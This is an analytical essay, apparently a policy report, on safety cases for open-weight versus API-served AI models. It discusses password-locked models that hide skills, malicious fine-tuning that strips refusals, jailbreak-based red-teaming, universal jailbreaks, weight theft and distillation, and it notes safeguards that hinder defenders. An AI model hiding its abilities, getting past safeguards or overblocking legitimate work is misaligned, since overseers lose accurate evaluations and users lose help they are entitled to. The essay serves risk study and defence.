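Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for long answers, such as programming and mathematics. A multiple-choice knowledge test required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in others, and could even restore skills that the group had locked with a different password. This is encouraging for testers who have good examples of only part of a dangerous task. However, examples from a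 subject that the group had never locked were much less effective, so harmless exercises in a neighbouring subject may not be a good substitute.

Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem. When the group trained the locked models on a weaker model's answers, many of which were wrong, they did better than the weaker model but often far worse than they could with the password. More examples of the same quality didn't bring them up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

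Testers who can't provide good demonstrations can sometimes use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model's own successful attempts. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, but only when the model sometimes succeeded before training. In mathematics, the method did much worse on one locked model, which started out so weak that it produced few correct answers to reward.

If a model can do something that its testers can't, they can't write good demonstrations of it, which seriously limits tests of dangerous abilities. They could still reward the model for successful hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. But checking an answer about a biological experiment may require a laboratory, and some of these experiments shouldn't be run at all.

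The group also tested whether these skills were easy to recover because it had hidden them with a little fine-tuning. It trained some tiny models to hide a skill from the start. Unlocking the skill took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

The experiments cover only skills that the right prompt would have revealed. They don't measure how much an attacker could add with web browsers, agent software or very large amounts of further training. Good fine-tuning results therefore address only part of the under-elicitation problem.

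### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss at its worst

OpenAI tried to cover both training and tools in its testing before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The company used its own most effective training methods to estimate what such an attacker might achieve.

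OpenAI carried out two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The first, anti-refusal training, rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The second aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology or hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and collected specialised data, some of it aimed at the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

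The biology results show most clearly why a developer can't rely on tests of the released version. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20%. The released gpt-oss model scored 0 because it refused to answer, so its score, like that of the invented model A, reflected its refusals rather than its knowledge. The altered model scored above the expert baseline.

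Refusals mattered much less in the other biology tests, most of which used harmless questions. The altered model did well on practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out, but it couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI attributes most of the overall improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser.

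To judge how dangerous the altered model was, the company compared it with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat a helpful-only version of o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On average, it scored about the same as o3 on four other tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

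OpenAI reasons that if o3 is below the threshold and the altered gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, then gpt-oss is below it too. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to decide what score on each test would be dangerous. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgement that o3 was below the threshold, and it doesn't show how far below either model was. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI says its study did not aim to settle the overall level of risk, but also says the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

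The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in the biology comparison. In the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss, which was tested without a browser.

Malicious fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Further training slightly raised its score on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. The company also tested the models on five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a series of steps. Every model scored 0% without hints.

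OpenAI tried several other ways of improving the hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. It found that the model often failed for reasons that had little to do with cybersecurity, such as wasting time on slow commands, using tools badly and abandoning promising approaches. Better agent software or a human supervisor might prevent these failures, so the scores may be a weaker guide to what the model could do with such support.

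Repeated attempts could also help. The company estimates that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Someone trying to break into a company's live network would probably set off alarms long before that, but someone looking for flaws in a private copy of open-source software could make as many attempts as they could afford.

### How close did OpenAI get to the worst case?

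The study was much more demanding than a test of refusals, but it produced only a lower bound on what the model could be made to do. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data were limited. The hacking challenges, for instance, included no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The tools were fairly basic, and other researchers have improved results by having one agent plan the work and pass tasks to other agents. OpenAI also says that more pretraining, perhaps on the documents it had filtered out, might have achieved more.

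Results on harmless proxy tasks can overstate or understate how much a model would help an attacker. The tests mostly measured single steps that might hold an attacker back, such as spotting what had gone wrong in an experiment. A model could be good at those steps and fail to help anyone complete an attack, or be bad at one of them and still help a person who was already good at it.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way or give them all the same tools, so it underestimated what they could be made to do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This is a problem for claims about marginal risk, but it doesn't weaken the inability argument, which depends on what gpt-oss itself could do.

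### Later releases

Few developers seem to have followed the example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Che and colleagues had earlier noted that Meta's reported tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include tampering.

Thinking Machines has since reported a similar test of Inkling. It published the model's full weights in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company says it fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested the fine-tuned models on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It found that they provided no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. FAR.AI separately tested Inkling for the same hazards.

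The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only the removal of refusals. It doesn't mention training the model to be better at biology or hacking, and it reports no scores or computing budget, so an outside reviewer can't judge how close the test came to the worst case. Specialised training is especially relevant because, according to Axios, the company is concentrating on customisation and offers Inkling on its own fine-tuning service. Many users will presumably train the model for specialised work, and some of that training could improve dual-use abilities without anyone intending harm.

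Shared test suites, such as the one from Hossain and colleagues, should make such tests easier for other developers to run. Casper and colleagues caution that existing suites don't cover every important kind of alteration, and that results can depend heavily on the settings. They also worry that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary evaluation.

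### Why the claim needs a margin of safety

Even a perfect test would measure only what people could do with the model on the day of the test. Tools and training data keep improving after release, and people can apply them to the old weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for the unused ability that simple changes can bring out. For example, a little fine-tuning combined with more reasoning before each answer can take a model well beyond its advertised performance.

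For unfamiliar kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues want the developer to watch for new risks, revise the safety case when they appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. A developer can't take a model offline once its weights are public, so it has to allow for later improvements before release.

A developer can require a margin of safety between the model's score and the threshold. Che and colleagues compare this to buildings, which engineers design to withstand several times the expected load. For an AI model, the margin has to cover ability that testers may have missed and improvements other people may make later.

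Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do 60% of a set of 200 proxy tasks. The testers remove its refusals, fine-tune it as well as they can and give it the best available tools. It scores 55%, and the developer publishes the weights. A year later, somebody releases better agent software that anyone with a copy of the model can use. The software raises the model's score to 63%, which is above the threshold, even though the weights haven't changed.

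The developer could have reduced this risk by setting a lower limit for release:

highest acceptable score = threshold − expected later gains − allowance for error in the test

With 200 tasks, a score near 50% could be off by about 7 points in either direction through chance alone. If the developer also expected later gains of 8 points, the limit would be 60 − 8 − 7, or 45%. The model would have exceeded that limit by 10 points. An allowance for under-elicitation would lower the limit further.

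The hardest number to estimate is the expected gain. A developer could test one of its older models with current tools and training methods to see how much it has improved since its release. That would give a starting point, but a new model might benefit more than an old one from the same tools. The gain may also depend on what the test measures. If an attack has ten independent steps and the model gets one try at each, an 80% success rate per step means it will complete the whole attack in about 11% of attempts (0.8<sup>10</sup>). Raising the rate per step to 90% would more than triple that, to about 35%.

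The same arithmetic makes a 0% score on a long task hard to interpret. A model that completes each of the ten steps half the time would succeed in about one attempt in a thousand, and one that completes each step 70% of the time would succeed in about one in 35. In a test with ten attempts, both would probably score 0%, even though the second is much closer to being dangerous. Testers can tell them apart by scoring the steps separately or by giving hints, as OpenAI did in its cyber ranges.

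The developer also has to decide how long the margin should last. Buhl and colleagues sketched a one-year buffer for a model behind an API, but published weights may need a much longer one. If gains of 8 points a year continued for three years, the limit in the example would fall from 45% to 29%. Newer open models may have made the old one irrelevant by then, but that is an argument about marginal risk rather than inability.

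## What can be claimed for a model behind an API that cannot be claimed for released weights?

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument may still be able to offer it through an API by arguing that safeguards keep the risk low. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. They assume that without safeguards the assistant would give meaningful help with some large-scale harm, which they accept rules out an inability argument. The developer must instead show that the assistant with its safeguards adds less than a stated amount of expected harm per year.

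The attackers in their example are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so the argument doesn't cover states or expert groups.

### How red-team effort becomes an estimate of risk

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them, using anything a novice could, including jailbreaks (prompting methods that bypass safeguards) bought on black markets. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a helpful-only version gives). It also records how long each person takes and plots requests answered against time spent.

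The curve means little if the red team doesn't try hard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues want contractors who have a record of defeating safeguards, earn bonuses for success, and own no shares in the developer. They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others.

Account bans would slow the red team and make its results erratic, so the developer doesn't enforce them during the main test. Instead, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time they would have needed to replace it. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team can't try.

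The test includes the developer's fixes. In the example, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red teamer could use a new jailbreak to get dozens of answers before the next update, while a real novice might only be able to use three a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards whenever a red teamer has obtained three answers.

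The next step is to estimate how many attackers would put up with the delay. In simplified form, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance of success after spending time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The red team's results change p. An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day would need r/Q days with an unrestricted model. With safeguards, the attacker would need r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time the red team took to get r answers past the safeguards, including delays from bans.

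Suppose 50 people a year make an attempt, and each needs 100 answers and can use 5 a day. The red team took 60 days to get 100 answers and would have lost eight accounts, each taking 5 days to replace, so the safeguards add 100 days. Anyone who persists to the end has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
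| No assistant | 200 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 30% | 1.5 |

The protected assistant adds 0.075 successes per year to what would have happened anyway, and the unprotected one adds 1.475. If the limit is 0.1 added successes per year, the developer can release the protected assistant.

The result depends heavily on guesses about attackers nobody has observed. If 4% of attackers, rather than 2%, would persist for 120 days, the protected assistant would add 0.175 successes, enough to make it fail. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

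The developer must also keep testing after release and respond when the risk estimate rises. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a simple method that makes the protected assistant answer any question as an unrestricted one would. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would have acted in time.

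### Which parts survive publication?

The example combines six safeguards. Only refusal training is stored in the assistant's own weights.

| Safeguard | What the provider does | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the assistant to decline | Every copy starts with it, but anyone can remove it |
| Identity checks | Makes it hard to open a new account after a ban | Downloaders need no account |
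| Filters on requests and answers | Blocks harmful exchanges and logs them | Users can run the model without them |
| Bans and reports to the police | Suspends repeat offenders and reports the worst | The developer doesn't see the offence |
| Rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Pays people who find weaknesses | The developer still learns of weaknesses, but can't fix existing copies |
| Regular fixes | Retrains the assistant and filters | Only people who choose to download the new version get them |

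Publishing the weights also changes how the effort required for misuse grows. Behind an API, E(r) can grow with every request, because each one may trigger a ban or expose a jailbreak that the provider then fixes. With a downloaded model, the attacker has to get past the safeguards only once. If finding and installing an altered copy takes a day, the attempt in the example takes 21 days instead of 120. About 30% of attackers would persist that long, so the published model would add nearly as much risk as one with no safeguards.

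A published model's refusals are therefore as weak as an API model's after someone has found a universal jailbreak, except that the developer can't restrict access a month later. A top-level claim in the safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment, partly because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that, with open weights, many people are both.

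Part of the developer's safety case would still apply if the weights were published. The developer also claims, based on tests of dangerous abilities, that the assistant can add serious risk in only one way. That is an inability argument about every other kind of harm, so it could still hold for published weights if the testers had also tried malicious fine-tuning. Measures that protect society more generally, such as repairing the software that runs critical infrastructure, would also keep working, because they reduce an attack's damage or its chance of success whatever model the attacker uses.

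### The leading closed models now depend on safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes inability as a core argument against misuse risk, but says that a model with dangerous capabilities needs explicit mitigations. By late 2026, the leading American companies had models that needed such mitigations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Two months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first model at the level above, Critical, for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

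- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI nonetheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. This is a safeguard argument, and the layers of protection OpenAI describes are refusals, automatic classifiers, and later detection of abuse. Astra also refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

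A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, has the same Critical rating. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its system card, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), compares the two models on a set of tasks that involved attacking programs with known flaws. Astra refused every task with its cyber filters on, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Like the invented model A, Astra did badly because of its safeguards, although its developer rates its hacking ability Critical.

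Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises CB-2 as the ability to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. The company decided that they had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complains that nobody knows what test result would have changed the decision. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to prepare scientific reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but gave no report more than 3 out of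 10 for feasibility.

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic is blunter about what its models can already do. According to Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet, the filing says Anthropic's most capable models have shown "capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons. It adds that safeguards are imperfect and that people have got past them. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, it wrote that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations", a conclusion that would not apply to a copy of the model without those mitigations.

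### What the ratings would mean for published weights

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the clearest example of how much depends on the provider. They are the same underlying model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), but the widely available Fable has stricter safeguards. When someone asks Fable to write an exploit, a classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos, which rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

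If Anthropic published the weights behind Fable, it would also be publishing the weights behind Mythos. People who downloaded them wouldn't have to go through the classifier, the older model or the application process. The model might still refuse some requests, but only until somebody removed the refusals.

The same reasoning applies to Astra. Its Critical rating describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", and releasing the weights would give that access to anyone who could afford to run the model. The cost might exclude many individuals, but probably not states or large criminal groups. Defenders could also use the model to look for flaws in their own software, so the overall effect on security is uncertain. But OpenAI could no longer use its safeguards to argue that the risk was low.

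Anthropic's CB-2 decision differs in that it is a claim about what the models can't do. In principle, that claim could also hold for published weights, but the company would first have to show that the models stayed below CB-2 after malicious fine-tuning for biology, with a margin for later improvements. Even then, it could not argue that the models are incapable of serious harm involving known weapons, because a model at CB-1 is already dangerous enough to need safeguards.

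### The objection that hosted models also lose their safeguards

Safeguards on hosted models fail too. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues cite joint testing by the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024, which found the models of the time highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Refusals have improved since then. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once.

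*The Open-Weight Paradox* extends the objection to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used it to weaken the safeguards of both Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI served through its API. This took as few as ten examples and cost less than 20 cents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying vulnerability, and argues that governments and companies should instead put controls on the hardware that runs AI models.

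The experiments used an older generation of models, but the objection is right about refusals. A provider that relied on refusal training alone could claim little more than a developer of open weights. An API provider can claim more because of what it can do before and after refusals fail.

A developer that serves a model through an API can see how people use it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that the users included state-backed research groups. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) notes that customers of the original Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for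 30 days. Such records let a developer spot a pattern spread over many harmless-looking requests. The disclosures don't show how many cases Anthropic missed, but nobody could have detected the disclosed ones if the users had been running private copies of the model.

The provider can also close an account or withdraw a whole model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The suspension had nothing to do with a jailbreak, but a provider could stop one in the same way.

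Finally, the provider can repair its safeguards. Anthropic has changed the safeguards on Fable several times since release, mostly to reduce false alarms. It cut the original model's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), and in early tests Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. A provider can tighten its filters as quickly as it loosens them, but each time it loosens them, it needs new evidence that the safeguard argument still holds.

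In the invented example, the added risk depends heavily on how quickly a provider can fix a jailbreak. If a new jailbreak removed all protection, the assistant would add 1.475 successes per year. An API provider that fixed the problem within a month would limit the total to about 0.12 additional successes. With released weights, the model would continue to add 1.475 per year for as long as people used it.

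These powers also apply to fine-tuning. The altered model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can screen the training examples, test the result, run its usual filters on the answers and delete the model if something is wrong.

### Where the objection holds

A provider gets these advantages only if it uses them. Suppose a company lets anyone with a credit card fine-tune its model, doesn't look at the training data, and applies no filters to the altered version. An attacker could then remove the refusals for a few dollars and use the model unnoticed. The company could still shut the model down, but it wouldn't know it had a reason to. Until it started checking for misuse, its safeguard argument would be hardly better than one for open weights.

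Even careful companies can leave gaps in their safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are presumably less likely to misuse a model than anonymous users, and Anthropic found and disclosed the gap, but it had to downgrade a risk verdict it had published in February. A safety case that assumes safeguards are always on needs evidence that someone checks whether they are.

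Special access for trusted customers creates another weak point. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), members of one OpenAI programme can use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. The safety argument for these users depends mainly on who they are. Infobae reports that OpenAI checks the identity and eligibility of applicants for GPT-6 Cyber and requires two-factor authentication and a list of approved internet addresses. An attacker who took over an approved account could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

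The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel handicapped by OpenAI's restrictions, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If these researchers are right, OpenAI's safeguards hinder defenders, and a provider should weigh that harm against the misuse the safeguards prevent.

Fast attacks are a more basic problem. The one-month response works in the example because a novice needs weeks or months of help. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues say their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave short attacks as an open question. A single working exploit might be enough for a serious cyberattack, and banning the user the next day wouldn't undo it. For a model like Astra, safeguards that act before an answer reaches the user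 therefore matter more than bans or fixes. Hosted and published models are most alike in this area, though a hosted model still has filters that users can't switch off.

### Why theft would undo the argument

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything with them that a downloader can do with open weights. The safeguard argument therefore fails for the stolen copy, so the argument must include the premise that the weights are secure.

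Even a small chance of theft can outweigh good safeguards. The protected assistant in the example added 0.075 successes per year, below the limit of 0.1. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody steals the weights and posts them online at the start of the year. The expected addition then rises above the limit, to 0.95 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 1.475, or about 0.145. The chance of theft would have to be below about 1.8% for the assistant to stay under the limit. Stronger safeguards on the hosted model could also bring the total under the limit, but they would not affect the stolen copy, which accounts for about half of it. If the chance of theft were 7%, the stolen copy alone would exceed the limit.

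Theft of a model's weights might be less harmful than their publication, since a thief may prefer to keep them secret. But the thief might be a government with the money and expertise to make full use of them, and a safety case about misuse by novices wouldn't cover that. The developer might also not discover the theft for months.

An attacker can reproduce some of a hosted model's capabilities without stealing its weights, by training another model to imitate its answers. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at this kind of distillation. The imitation may be much weaker than the original, but its owner can run it without the provider's safeguards. A provider therefore has to watch for customers who collect answers on a large scale, even if each request is harmless.

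Anthropic has delayed work on a new model partly to better protect its weights. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was a precaution and that no security incident had prompted it.

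## How do company frameworks and official rules treat the release of weights?

Companies have written most of the rules that govern their own releases of weights. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document describing how a company plans to manage serious risks as its models improve. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

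For open weights, the important details in a company framework or official rule are whether testers measure the model's ability with the safeguards removed, whether refusals may count as protection, and what a developer must do when the model crosses a capability threshold.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must estimate everything an attacker could get out of a model, using the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. The extent of this testing should depend on the access users will have. The framework gives the example of fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

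The rule about refusals also applies to hosted models, so refusals can't lower a model's capability rating. According to the framework's change log, OpenAI has also moved beyond the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" as a test of whether safeguards work.

Publishing the weights of an existing model triggers a new assessment if OpenAI's earlier report on the model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. That would surely be true of a safeguards report that relied on banning accounts.

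The framework is less clear about what refusals are worth once the weights are public. To show that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model at its High threshold, OpenAI can make any of these claims:

- **Robustness.** Users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, for example because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring.** OpenAI would stop or catch malicious users before they did too much harm.
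- **Trust-based access.** The people who get access won't misuse it.

OpenAI can't monitor private copies or choose who downloads public weights, so robustness is the only safeguard in its framework that could still apply. The framework doesn't say whether a developer can claim robustness for published weights. It suggests supporting the claim with red-teaming, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and records of past jailbreaks, but doesn't mention testing whether refusals survive retraining. It also tells OpenAI to identify the plausible ways harm could occur in the proposed deployment and find a safeguard for each. Retraining the model to remove its refusals is an obvious way to cause harm when the weights are public, so a careful reader would conclude that refusals aren't enough.

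The framework also lists filtered training data, alongside refusal training, as support for robustness. If filtering works, the model does worse on the capability tests even after its refusals are removed. Counting filtering as a safeguard too would credit the developer twice.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold must have strong security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. The framework does not expressly forbid publishing such a model's weights, but OpenAI would probably struggle to justify it, because it would be releasing the weights that the security controls protect and relying on robustness alone. At the next threshold, Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

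*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. This is a bigger problem for published weights, because OpenAI couldn't undo the release if it had judged the safeguards too generously.

The framework does leave some room for arguments about marginal risk. Suppose a rival released a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own, provided that:

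- doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change
- its safeguards remained more protective than the rival's.

If the rival had published its weights, a hosted model could easily meet the last condition, but a second open-weight model would struggle to meet it because downloaders could remove its refusals, just as they could the rival's.

This clause changes only the safeguards OpenAI requires. The High threshold in biology compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, so the spread of capable open models since then can't lower a new model's rating. OpenAI therefore can't use marginal risk to claim that a model lacks the ability.

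These rules may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. In September, OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework to rate its model Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the company's protections as alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Of these, only alignment is stored in the weights and would be copied with them.

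### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Securing a model largely means keeping its weights from being stolen, so a requirement for stronger security is hard to reconcile with publishing them. *MAIAM* criticizes all three companies' frameworks for detailing what a developer must do as capability rises but specifying little about who else may obtain that capability.

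OpenAI acknowledges that its practice of writing separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallels Anthropic's policy. This separation is useful for open weights because a developer that must report on the two separately can't easily present a model's refusal to do something as an inability to do it.

Meta's framework bears more directly on open weights, because Meta has published the weights of many of its models. Tse and colleagues cite its current version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, as an example of a developer admitting that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. Identifying risks therefore depends mostly on the assessment before release.

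### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open-weight models close to the frontier. They adapted it from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab that often relied on the developer's ability to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. They replaced the measures that depend on such control.

Tse and colleagues are unusually direct about worst-case testing. Besides the fine-tuning tests described earlier, they want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. They also want developers to retest the model after any material change in its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release method.

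Simulated tampering has been described as giving a tighter upper bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's wording is safer because it describes any one round of testing as giving a lower bound.

To decide how much risk is too much, developers should weigh four things together:

- the environment in which people will use the model
- who might cause harm with it
- what the model enables them to do
- how well society can withstand the harm.

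A release crosses the threshold when the first three outpace the fourth. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four together rather than testing each separately, and give no formula for combining them. The same model could be acceptable for a society that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable for one that doesn't. People everywhere can download the weights, so a developer would presumably have to plan for the least prepared society, but the framework refers only to "the receiving society".

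The framework sets lower thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, partly because it considers four tiers of actor, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources. An API provider can exclude some of these actors, but publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. Tse and colleagues add that open-weight models are used in more varied settings, where nobody can supervise them. They also think the thresholds might rise if the open-model community gets better at finding and fixing threats.

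The assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that people have altered to remove safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases the model in stages, restricts access to approved users, or offers it through an API while it evaluates a weight release |
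| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the framework considers unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again |

The green zone comes close to requiring an inability argument. A developer can't qualify by showing that its model refuses harmful requests, because the altered versions have to be acceptable too. A model with some dangerous ability could still qualify if society could absorb the resulting harm or if the release added little to existing risk.

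The yellow zone gives developers an intermediate option, such as the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which the framework cites. But a controlled download keeps the weights restricted only if no approved user leaks a copy. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can offer only responses by the wider community.

Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This framework saves effort but becomes risky as the frontier advances, because if the best closed models are far past a dangerous level, a model well below them could be past it too. The red lines don't move with the frontier, and light testing might not reveal that a model had crossed one. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers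 to review how risk accumulates over successive releases, each of which might look acceptable by itself.

### Is safety training really the only mitigation left?

Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is true if the alternatives are access controls such as bans and identity checks.

But the framework's own chapter on mitigation contradicts the broader claim. It describes filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences. The effects of filtering last after release, even if people can eventually teach the model what was removed.

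The chapter lists other continuing measures. Optional filters can deter unsophisticated users, hosting platforms can check who downloads a model, and watermarks may help investigators trace an altered copy.

One could defend the statement by treating filtering as a reduction in the model's ability rather than as a mitigation. That would fit the distinction between inability and safeguard arguments, but "mitigation" is the framework's own term for filtering. A developer might read the statement as permission to count refusals when estimating the remaining risk. But according to the same passage, safety training is easy to undo, so the remaining risk should be close to that of the model without its refusals, which is how it is treated in the green zone.

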